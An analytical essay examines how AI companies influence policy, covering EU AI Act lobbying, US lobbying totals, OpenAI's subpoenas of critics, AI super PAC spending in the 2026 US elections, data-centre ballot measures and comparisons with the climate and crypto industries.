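Companies lobbied over the EU AI Act for years. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 interview study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports that 77 percent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with the industry. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements.

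Open-source software is one of the few issues on which a company's request can be compared with the final text. Google asked the EU to make clear that the act did not apply to open-source software. The EU granted only part of this exemption, although Yew and Judge say that it granted the exemption. The act exempts free and open-source systems unless they fall into the high-risk or prohibited categories or are subject to certain transparency rules. Many open-source developers with no connection to Google also wanted an exemption, so Google's lobbying may not explain even the partial one.

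The larger retreat came after the act passed. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November the Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. Parliament and the member governments agreed on a postponement in May 2026.

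The Commission's stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. This was true, and it would have been a problem even without lobbying. But unfinished standards justify only a temporary delay, and the Commission also proposed to loosen some requirements permanently. By then its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had moved from calling for "simplification" to advocating deregulation outright, according to *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026).

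The companies that build the largest models did not get the same relief. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What lobbying disclosures can show

Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the specialist AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. The specialists' spending is growing faster than Meta's. OpenAI reported $1.76 million in 2024 and Anthropic reported $720,000.

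As in the climate records, each total covers every subject a company lobbied on, so none measures spending on AI rules alone. Meta's total covers children's online safety, privacy, competition law and taxes as well as AI. Much of Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying concerns AI, but that includes government contracts, energy supply and export controls on chips, which are separate from safety rules. The totals also would not distinguish Anthropic's spending in favour of a safety bill from OpenAI's spending against it.

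Federal totals also exclude lobbying in state capitals, where SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act were decided. OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento in the spring of 2024, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*, and that cost would appear in California's records. The totals also leave out advertising. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* describes how a coalition led by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator ran Facebook and Instagram ads in 2025 against a California bill on chatbots for children.

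A count of lobbyists avoids some of these problems. Wei and colleagues cite research by Public Citizen's Cheng and Tanglis, who found that the number of federal lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent in 2023 and that 85 percent of them worked for industry. These figures measure who lobbied, but not what they achieved. Meng and Rode tried to estimate how much lobbying changed the 2009 climate bill's chances of passing, but nobody has yet done this for an AI bill.

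### Influence without a lobbyist

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts to find out how else companies influence policy and which channels matter most. The experts came from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) | How it works |
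|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider, for example by presenting regulation as a threat in a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies and trade associations press their case in meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund research or supply computing power that universities cannot afford |
| Information management | 9 | Companies decide what officials learn about their models |
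| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives and engineers as the people who really understand AI |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence news coverage, which in turn influences officials |

The study lists the channels well but is a poor measure of their strength. Fifteen mentions of agenda-setting show that experts worried about it, but a different 17 experts might have chosen differently. The study is also dated on donations. Only four interviewees considered them an important channel, because the interviews took place a year and a half before Leading the Future existed.

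Wei and colleagues count industry influence as regulatory capture only if it leads to a policy that goes against the public interest. By that standard, most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured, though many were concerned about the industry's influence. They worried mainly about rules that were too weak. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the form of capture that David Sacks accuses Anthropic of. One of the three thought this made little sense when training a model could cost a billion dollars, since the expense alone would keep most rivals out.

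One former congressional staffer said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to catch up. California's SB 53 fits this description quite well, since the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks when the law made them compulsory. The legal duty is still worth something, because a company could previously abandon its framework whenever it became inconvenient and can now be fined for failing to follow it.

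Yew and Judge look at how safety research can serve a company's interests. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between using technology to avoid an existing law and using it to change what a future law will require. In an example of the first, a messaging company that encrypts its users' messages so that it can't read them also escapes many costly demands to hand them over.

Their main example of the second is the testing of AI models for dangerous abilities. Companies say these tests are rigorous enough to support their voluntary commitments but too immature to support binding law. Yew and Judge argue that this keeps attention on research and voluntary standards. Some of the same companies fund academic research on testing, which adds to the field's authority.

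The two descriptions are less contradictory than they sound, because a test can be good enough to guide a company's own decisions but too unreliable to settle a lawsuit. Yew and Judge also say they aren't claiming the tests are useless. They show that the argument is convenient for companies and that companies make it often, but not that it changed a particular law. SB 1047 is an awkward case for them, since the company they quote ended up supporting the bill.

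Birhane and colleagues identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles about the EU negotiations and three international AI summits. The most common involved narratives about regulation, such as the claim that it stifles innovation.

That claim is questionable evidence of capture, because some people who believe it have no connection with the industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) argues that legislators have overreacted to new technologies since the printing press, and that special rules tend to protect the large companies that help to write them. On this view, ordinary law on fraud, negligence and contracts can already deal with most harms from AI. The argument works better for defamation by a chatbot than for the disasters that SB 1047 was about, because negligence law mostly compensates people after an injury, and compensation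 is little help when thousands of people have died.

Researchers have long worried that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information that nobody else can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,664 public comments that organisations and individuals sent to federal agencies in 40 AI-related consultations. Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared groups, adjusting for comment length.

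Businesses cited fewer sources than almost every other group. In comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may be leaving legal arguments to trade associations. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work.

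Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of companies capturing regulators through public comments alone. That seems right, but citations are only a rough measure of how much information a comment provides. A company that describes how its own model behaves may tell an agency something valuable without citing anything. The study also excluded reports attached to comments, where a company might put its technical evidence, and did not examine what the agencies did afterwards. Companies that can get private meetings have less need to persuade agencies through public comments.

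### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. The subpoenas arose from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, was trying to stop it from becoming a more conventional company.

The best-known case involves Nathan Calvin, who had listed the amendments to SB 1047 and by then was the top lawyer at Encode, a small group that sponsored SB 53. Calvin wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home one evening in August, while legislators were still negotiating the bill. The subpoena covered his private messages about SB 53, among other things. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI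 had demanded information about the group's funding and its contacts with journalists and politicians.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position in the lawsuit. He said it was reasonable for OpenAI to want to know whether Musk was behind the groups attacking its plans, and that subpoenas are a normal way to find out. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only asked that it match other standards. But Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the episode did not look good.

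Kwon's explanation covers part of what OpenAI did. Encode had joined OpenAI's legal dispute with Musk, so it could expect questions about who funds it. It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state safety bill to defend itself against Musk. Kwon's explanation is also harder to apply to the Midas Project, which had not filed a brief in the case.

The subpoenas don't seem to have affected SB 53, which passed in September with Encode still campaigning for it. They may have done more harm to the groups themselves. Answering a subpoena takes lawyers and time, and a group with a handful of employees has far less of either to spare than OpenAI. Johnston said the Midas Project had trouble finding an insurer afterwards.

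## What did AI money achieve in the 2026 elections?

AI super PACs spent about $79 million on the 2026 congressional elections, but it is hard to identify a seat where their money clearly changed the result. The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores in New York, and another supporter of AI regulation won that race. The industry also lost the close general election race on which it spent the most. A super PAC can also gain influence by frightening politicians it never attacks, but that influence is hard to judge from election results.

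### The Fairshake model

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future copied, raises a great deal of money and spends heavily against a few politicians who want strict rules for crypto. It also gives smaller sums to many candidates who are likely to win anyway, which earns goodwill and makes its win record look better.

In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California, and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, a New York congressman. All three lost. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argues that this probably made many other candidates hesitate to propose rules for crypto. She thinks the strategy worked because most voters weren't paying attention to the subject. The advertisements also avoided mentioning crypto, according to Fortune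 (2024).

Brown, Porter and Bowman might all have lost even if Fairshake had spent nothing. Brown was running in Ohio, which Donald Trump carried by 11 points in 2024, Porter was running against the better-funded Adam Schiff, and a pro-Israel super PAC spent several times as much as Fairshake against Bowman. But Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat almost immediately, and politicians had no way to check the claim.

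Fairshake's 2026 record shows how little a win rate can mean. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separates the close races from the rest:

| Fairshake's races in 2026 | Won | Total | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| All | 84 | 92 | 91% |

By Fairshake's own count, its side won 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. But about half of the $154.5 million it spent backed losing candidates.

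Fairshake's 56 percent win rate in competitive races isn't evidence that its money influenced the results, because ten wins out of 18 is close to what chance would produce. If the money had no effect and every race were a coin toss, Fairshake would win nine on average, and between five and 13 about 97 percent of the time. But 18 races are also too few to rule out a useful effect. Reliably detecting that a super PAC had raised its candidates' chances from 50 to 60 percent would take roughly 200 close races, and no industry fights that many in one election.

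Brown ran again in 2026, for Ohio's other Senate seat, and won. Crypto groups spent $64 million on the race, compared with $40 million on the one he lost, which suggests that the national mood mattered more than the money. Crypto lobbyists then tried to repair their relations with the Democrats, who had won both chambers of Congress, but met a good deal of resentment, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026).

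Fairshake's reputation had not always been enough to pass laws either. The crypto industry won a law on stablecoins, digital coins tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. But shortly before the election, its main bill, the Clarity Act, fell far short of the 60 Senate votes it needed (White, 2026, *Issue 110*). Brown had not yet won, so senators' fear of Fairshake should have been close to its peak.

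### The fight over Alex Bores

New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, is so Democratic that the June primary effectively chooses its member of Congress. Bores, a state assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act, was one of several Democrats running for the seat Jerry Nadler was giving up. Leading the Future made him its main target, and Public First and several other groups spent heavily to support him.

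Micah Lasher, another assembly member, won with 39 percent of the vote. Bores came second, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, was a distant third. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies that had taken an interest in the race: "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". (Neither company had paid for the advertisements directly, at least on the public record. OpenAI says it has given nothing to any super PAC, and Anthropic says its gifts could not go towards elections.)

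Published totals for the race differ mainly because they include different groups. They agree that Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against Bores. For spending in support of Bores, Rogelberg gives $19 million and Stan about $15 million. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First, together spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, which leaves about $13 million for Public First.

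We can check the $19 million against another total. White (2026) reports in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* that AI and crypto groups spent a combined $105.6 million on this primary and the Senate contests in Ohio and Nebraska. Ohio accounts for $64.2 million and Nebraska for about $14 million, so the primary must have drawn about $27 million. Subtracting Leading the Future's share leaves $19 million. Most likely, Public First spent about $13 million of this and other groups spent $6 million. Stan's $15 million is a little high for Public First alone, unless it includes advertisements against Bores's rivals, which Sledge's figure would leave out.

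Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one and still lost. Kovacevich, the trade group leader, told Rogelberg that the supporters had wanted to be able to say they had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion". Leading the Future also got a poor return on its $8 million. Bores, who knew the details of AI safety law, did not get into Congress, though its spending may not be the reason. The legislator who beat him had co-sponsored the same law and had just criticised the industry on camera.

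Nobody can say whether the $8 million decided the result. Lasher was already the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, backed him with $10 million. But Bores finished only a few thousand votes behind, according to Nathan Calvin of Encode. In a race that close, the attacks, Bloomberg's money or many other things could have made the difference.

### Did the attacks help him?

Calvin told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash against its campaign then brought him close to winning. In an article published the day before the primary, Piper also described the attacks as a failure that gained Bores support.

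The attacks certainly made Bores better known. State legislators rarely get national coverage, and being the first target of a $100 million super PAC is a good story. But little-known candidates often gain support as voters learn who is running. Bores also had $19 million of spending on his side, an enormous sum for a House primary, which could explain a large rise in support by itself.

The attacks probably helped attract that money, just as Leading the Future had prompted Michael Cohen's gift to Public First. So Calvin could be right that the attacks helped Bores even if few voters resented them, because they alarmed people who could pay for advertisements. A rise in his overall support could come from either the resentment or the advertisements, but polls comparing voters who had seen the attacks with similar voters who had not would help separate the two.

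Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat, which Calvin also took as a sign that the group knew it was not responsible. This is weak evidence, because the winner had just denounced the group and it would have had little to gain from a victory statement, whatever it believed about its influence.

### From primaries to the general election

By White's count, the $79 million went to races for 68 House and Senate seats, with $50.2 million spent to benefit Democrats and $28.8 million to benefit Republicans. This split overstates how much the industry favored Democrats. White's method seems to count an attack on one Democrat in a primary as help for the other Democrats, so the $8 million spent against Bores would count as benefiting Democrats. The New York primary alone probably accounts for more than half of the Democratic total.

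The two main networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, according to Sledge, about four-fifths of their spending on candidates. By late October, only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White found that 72 percent of the money went to competitive races, but that figure covers crypto as well as AI and includes close primaries. The Ohio Senate race and the fight over Bores account for a large part of it.

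Sledge says the AI groups pulled back because they realised how unpopular their industry had become. Some evidence supports this. Leading the Future's main super PAC still had $31.5 million in mid-summer, according to Axios, but the network spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Spending may also have focused on primaries because money goes further there. Parties and their allies already spend heavily on the close races that decide control of Congress, so another million dollars attracts little attention. It has more effect in a primary, and in a district that is safe for one party, the winner of that party's primary is almost certain to take office. A network that wanted to gain friendly legislators cheaply would have concentrated on primaries even if AI had been popular with voters.

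White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, lists the twelve competitive general election races with AI or crypto money that had a clear winner by the morning after the election. Nine of them involved AI money:

| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | More than $4 million from Leading the Future for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
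| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary; $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI rules | Don Davis (D) |
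| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Ashley Hinson (R) | Josh Turek (D) |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (R); $977,000 from You Can Push Back, a group focused on AI regulation, for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | Manny Rutinel (D) |
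| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Pete Ricketts (R) |

Democrats won eight of the nine races. Public First lost in Alabama, where it had backed a Republican, and won in Colorado, where it had opposed one. Party therefore predicts the results much better than the source of the AI money does. In a wider count of the closest races, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) also found that most Republicans backed by either camp lost.

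The obvious explanation for these losses is the national swing. According to *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026), the election was a little over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested, so a Republican who seemed tied in October would on average have lost by about that much. The AI groups made some of their choices before anyone could know this, and even groups that judged candidates well would have lost most of these races.

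The largest of these expenditures was in South Carolina. Stan puts the spending there at $4.8 million, and White's earlier count was nearly $4.1 million, including the Republican runoff. AI came up in the campaign when Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". The issue may have cost Graham votes, but a Democratic wave this large could have beaten her without it. Public First described the night as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the losses of Republicans that Public First had supported.

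### How Leading the Future kept score

Leading the Future emphasized its results in primaries. CNBC reported that 25 of the first 28 candidates it supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Its 96 percent success rate in the decided races was higher than Fairshake's. In July a spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that the network would keep building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions".

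Much of this record is padded in the same way as Fairshake's. Kovacevich noted that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win. Buckhout also counted as a success in the spring, when Leading the Future helped her win a crowded Republican primary, but she lost in November. Bores's defeat would count as a win if the tally included candidates the network opposed, but Lasher's record on AI is similar to his.

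Some of the primaries were competitive, however. Fox News reported that Leading the Future spent more than $1 million in Illinois to help Melissa Bean defeat several candidates to her left. Bean had represented the district before and was well known, but that is a lot of money in an open primary and may have helped. If the network changed any result in its favour, it was probably in a race like this one, which got far less attention than the fight over Bores.

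Its one early loss was also in Illinois. Its Democratic arm spent more than $1 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman with a fraud conviction, who lost to Donna Miller. Public First's Democratic arm spent about $1 million against him. Matt Brown (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* that advertisements in the state's primaries only occasionally mentioned AI or crypto, and mostly promised to oppose Trump and support liberal policies. The result is therefore very weak evidence of what Illinois voters thought of AI regulation.

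Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, although OpenAI's president had supplied part of the money. His remark is weak evidence that the spending had failed to influence anyone, because he made it a month before the general election, when OpenAI was already keeping its distance from the network.

### Data centres and public opinion

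Voters were much clearer about data centres. Stan reports that they voted against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. The measures were in ten states, according to CNBC, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

The figure of 40 out of 41 exaggerates the opposition for much the same reason that Fairshake's 91 percent exaggerates its influence. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, and places that welcome a data centre have no reason to hold a vote. Still, these local votes had real consequences, and losing nearly all of them is a bad result for the industry.

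Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres also helped Democrats win Congress. It may have helped in particular states, but Democrats did well almost everywhere, including places where nobody was planning a data centre. Campaigning against data centres didn't always succeed in primaries. In Utah, Karianne Lisonbee lost to Blake Moore, a Republican congressman, after making a huge proposed data centre central to her challenge. Moore had declined to oppose the project outright.

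Opposing a data centre is also different from wanting safety rules for advanced models. The best evidence on regulation itself comes from polls. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 58 percent of Americans were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate it too much. In a Gallup poll that year, 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result.

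These majorities are large, but people give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster, and "rules" can mean almost anything from a warning label to a ban. AI also remained a low priority in the Blue Rose Research survey, though its importance had risen more than that of any other issue. Piper argues that this rise makes Fairshake's strategy fail for AI, because a super PAC can more easily punish politicians over a subject that voters ignore. That seems right as a prediction about the next few years, but the 2026 elections only partly tested it because most voters still chose on other grounds.

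### What campaign money can buy

The effect of campaign spending is hard to measure, mainly because strong candidates attract more money. In 1994, the economist Steven Levitt tried to get around this by studying House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. This holds the candidates' abilities roughly constant, so changes in spending should explain more of the change in the vote. Levitt found that spending an extra $100,000, worth about $250,000 today, raised a candidate's vote share by less than a third of a percentage point.

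At that rate, the $600,000 that Public First spent against Evans in Colorado would have moved the result by less than one point. The estimate is only a rough guide, because candidates' own spending isn't quite the same as a super PAC's advertising and campaigning has changed since 1994. The national swing probably moved the result several times as much.

Experiments give similar results for general elections. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and concluded that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, about zero effect on whom people vote for in general elections. Most voters choose by party, and more campaigning doesn't change that. Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't help voters choose. In another experiment, during Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for governor of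 Texas, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomized where and when about $2 million of advertising ran. The ads strongly affected voters' preferences, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week.

This research supports the AI networks' decision to spend mainly in primaries. It also makes the New York result less surprising, because when both sides advertise heavily, the effects of their ads may largely cancel out, and each side's last million dollars has much less effect than its first.

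Money can also buy attention from politicians who have already won. In a 2016 study, Kalla and Broockman helped a political group ask for meetings with members of Congress, and randomly varied whether the group said the attendees were donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to take part when they knew they would be meeting donors. This is the best argument for Leading the Future's gifts to safe candidates, which cannot change who wins but may make the winner more willing to listen. The gifts may still not change votes on AI bills, since studies of contributions and congressional votes have generally found little or no effect.

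### Deterrence without a win

A threat can work even if the group making it never wins a race. A state legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI safety bill might see a 5 percent chance of being attacked as Alex Bores was. If an attack would reduce the legislator's chance of re-election by 10 percentage points, sponsoring the bill reduces it by an average of only half a point (0.05 × 10). But the legislator may have twenty other bills to choose from, none of which carries this risk, and surviving an attack takes months of fundraising and advertising. Dropping the bill could therefore be sensible.

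The economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan made a general version of this argument in 2013. In their model, interest groups gain influence by threatening to support a politician's opponent. If the politician gives way, the group doesn't have to carry out the threat, so spending records understate its power. On this view, the roughly $20 million that Leading the Future still had after the election could be giving it some influence even while unspent.

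Kovacevich thinks this is part of both networks' purpose. Leading the Future wants politicians to believe it will attack them if they push for AI rules without the industry's input, and Public First wants them to believe it will support them.

There is a little evidence that the threat works. Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, reports that Democrats were warned not to cross the industry and quotes the view that "in a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing". That is plausible, but the warnings don't show that any Democrats heeded them.

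The best-known evidence on the other side is also from Utah. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop his AI transparency bill. Fiefia responded by attacking AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his campaign for the state senate. He won and said he would keep working on AI. Axios concluded from his and Lasher's victories that challenging the industry was not proving politically toxic.

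The results for politicians who spoke up don't show whether the threat of industry spending silenced others, because anyone it silenced would not have run on AI regulation and so would not be among the winners or losers. A more useful test would compare legislators who were about to face a difficult primary with those who were not. If the first group became less likely to sponsor AI bills after Leading the Future began, deterrence would be a good explanation.

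The fight over Bores probably made the threat of attack less frightening for candidates for Congress, since it showed that an attack can bring its target fame and $19 million from the other side. State legislators have less reason to feel safe, because their races are cheap, Meta budgeted $65 million for those races, and Public First is unlikely to defend little-known committee chairs in every state.

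## Is the AI industry repeating the climate counter-movement?

The AI industry is only partly repeating the climate counter-movement. Several organisations that fought carbon limits now oppose state AI laws and make much the same argument about cost. But there is little sign that AI companies have funded efforts to cast doubt on AI's risks on a comparable scale, and some of them publicise those risks. The companies' election spending follows a different model, which they took from the cryptocurrency industry.

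### The warning from tobacco and oil

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018) summarises a warning by the institute's director, Seth Baum, that AI companies might one day exploit uncertainty about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Tobacco companies had exploited uncertainty about the link between smoking and cancer, and opponents of climate policy had done something similar. At the time, Baum found only hints of this in AI, mostly from researchers protecting their field's reputation and funding.

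Baum expected such a campaign to work unusually well. Many of the people best placed to judge AI work for the companies that build it, whereas climate scientists don't generally work for coal companies. Many AI researchers were also already sceptical because earlier promises about the technology had failed, so companies would not need to pay to create doubt. A scientific consensus is also less likely on AI than on climate, because climate projections rest on fairly simple physics and nobody has an equally simple theory of intelligence.

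The last point still looks right, but the first has turned out differently so far, since some of the best-informed employees have given money to the campaign for regulation.

Other writers have drawn the same parallel. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) says that tobacco companies called cigarettes safe and that oil companies rejected concerns about warming "despite knowing better". In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Most of the computer science professors they examined had at some time worked for a big technology company or taken its money. These ties give companies a way to influence research, but computer scientists would have them even if no company had ever worried about regulation.

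Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy can serve the purpose Baum feared. They print three unattributed statements that are hard to tell apart, each asking for more evidence before anyone acts. The statements come from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, the climate contrarian Fred Singer in 1990, and members of Congress who opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024.

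Similar wording is weak evidence of a similar strategy, though, because anyone who thinks a claim is unproven will ask for proof. The amount of evidence available at the time matters more. The US Surgeon General had reported that smoking causes lung cancer a year before the doctor testified. Singer's statement is harder to judge, since the IPCC did not report a discernible human influence on the climate until 1995. In 2024, nobody had seen an AI model cause the mass deaths that SB 1047 aimed to prevent.

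Casper and colleagues have a stronger case on disclosure. A prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy omitted company ties held by five of its 17 authors, including a Meta vice-president and co-founders of several AI start-ups. But one of the five, Fei-Fei Li, later co-led the expert group whose work became the basis for SB 53, and it is difficult to think of a paid climate contrarian who helped to shape a carbon law. Casper and colleagues themselves want laws that produce more evidence.

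The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2026) also compares AI companies with tobacco companies in *We've been here before!*, accusing them of misleading people to sell products. She mainly objects that AI companies exaggerate what AI can do, whereas Baum feared that they would play down what it might do.

### Companies that publicise the danger

Others think AI companies are doing the opposite of the climate counter-movement by warning the public about their own technology. The Global Climate Coalition publicly attacked climate science after its own scientists had privately rejected the contrarians' arguments. Leading AI executives have signed a statement that ranks AI with nuclear war as a threat, and Anthropic has asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous models. In August 2026, AI companies published an open letter warning of cyberattacks, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog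 Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026).

Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction playbook*, explains why an AI company might talk this way. To raise capital, its leaders have to tell investors that AI will transform the world, but then the public can reasonably ask why private companies should be in charge of it. Oil companies didn't have this problem, because investors didn't need to believe in global warming to invest in oil. Mulgan, a former adviser to the British government, says AI companies respond with distraction, funding university centres on ethics but never on governance, and nearly always offering work on model safety as an alternative to legislation.

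*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) collects several related arguments that critics had made earlier, including that talk of extinction lets executives dominate the debate and draws attention away from copyright, surveillance and low pay. Some conservatives also distrust the warnings, but they compare the people giving them to the climate movement. *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* (Strom, 2026) treats fear of AI as another panic that gives elites more control.

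Nothing a company says could count against these accounts if they treat denials as doubt-mongering and warnings as distraction. How the company acts on binding rules is a better test. Public Citizen's complaint about the August letter is stronger because it accuses the industry of blocking rules against dangers that the industry itself describes. But the charge fits the companies that opposed SB 1047 better than it fits Anthropic, which ended up supporting the bill.

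It is also not unusual for an industry to endorse regulation in principle. ExxonMobil publicly supported a carbon tax for years. Keith McCoy, the Exxon lobbyist whom Greenpeace UK's journalists recorded, said that this gave the company a talking point and that he did not expect such a tax to happen. Supporting a distant federal law could carry as little political risk for an AI company, so the two industries may differ less in their stance on regulation than they first seem to.

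### Crypto as the closer precedent

Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) and Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* both trace the AI industry's election campaign to a much more recent model than the climate counter-movement, the crypto industry's spending in 2024. Transformer quotes a person familiar with how the crypto super PAC Fairshake approached politicians as saying "if you are anti we will tear you apart". The crypto industry needed politicians to believe that opposing digital coins was politically dangerous, which it could do without persuading anybody that the coins were safe.

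Some of the same people are involved too, and not only Josh Vlasto. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* describes a network of former Targeted Victory employees who campaign against AI laws. Targeted Victory is a Republican consulting firm with close ties to the crypto campaign. Campaign Legal Center also thinks AI donors are closely following crypto's example, though it counts oil and drug companies among their predecessors.

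Crypto is the best of the three comparisons for the super PACs, but it never faced a rival network as large as Public First, and most voters had no strong feelings about it. Piper calls Leading the Future "a bet against AI's own importance" by people who are building the technology. The comparison also leaves out the think tanks and advocacy groups that oppose AI laws, which resemble the climate case more closely.

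Crypto and AI companies have a harder task in Congress than opponents of the carbon cap did. Those opponents wanted nothing to pass, so they needed only 41 senators. Crypto companies wanted Congress to pass favourable laws, and AI companies want it to override the states, so both need 60 votes in the Senate. In state capitals the AI industry is usually trying to stop bills, which is one reason to expect the climate counter-movement's record to be a better guide there.

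### The cases side by side

| Question | Climate | AI | How well does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is disputed? | Measured warming and its causes, and the cost of cutting emissions | Mostly forecasts of severe harm, and the cost of rules | Poorly on the science, because honest people can disagree more about a forecast; well on cost |
| Is the industry united? | Mostly opposed to limits, but some companies bargained for a bill | Split, with Anthropic funding a group that wants stronger rules | Partly; the climate side was less united than people remember |
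| Can the public trace the money? | About three-quarters of contributions to the think tanks have no identified source | Most super PAC donors to Leading the Future have names; those behind Public First mostly do not | Partly; different disclosure rules explain much of the contrast |
| How long has it lasted? | Since 1989 | On a large scale in elections, since 2025 | Poorly; decades of funding build institutions that one election cannot |
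| Which party hosts it? | Republicans, almost solidly by 2010 | Both parties have supporters and opponents | Poorly for now, though this could change |
| What does the public think? | Opinion split by party and followed political leaders | Large majorities want safeguards but rank AI low | Partly; low priority helps opponents in both cases |

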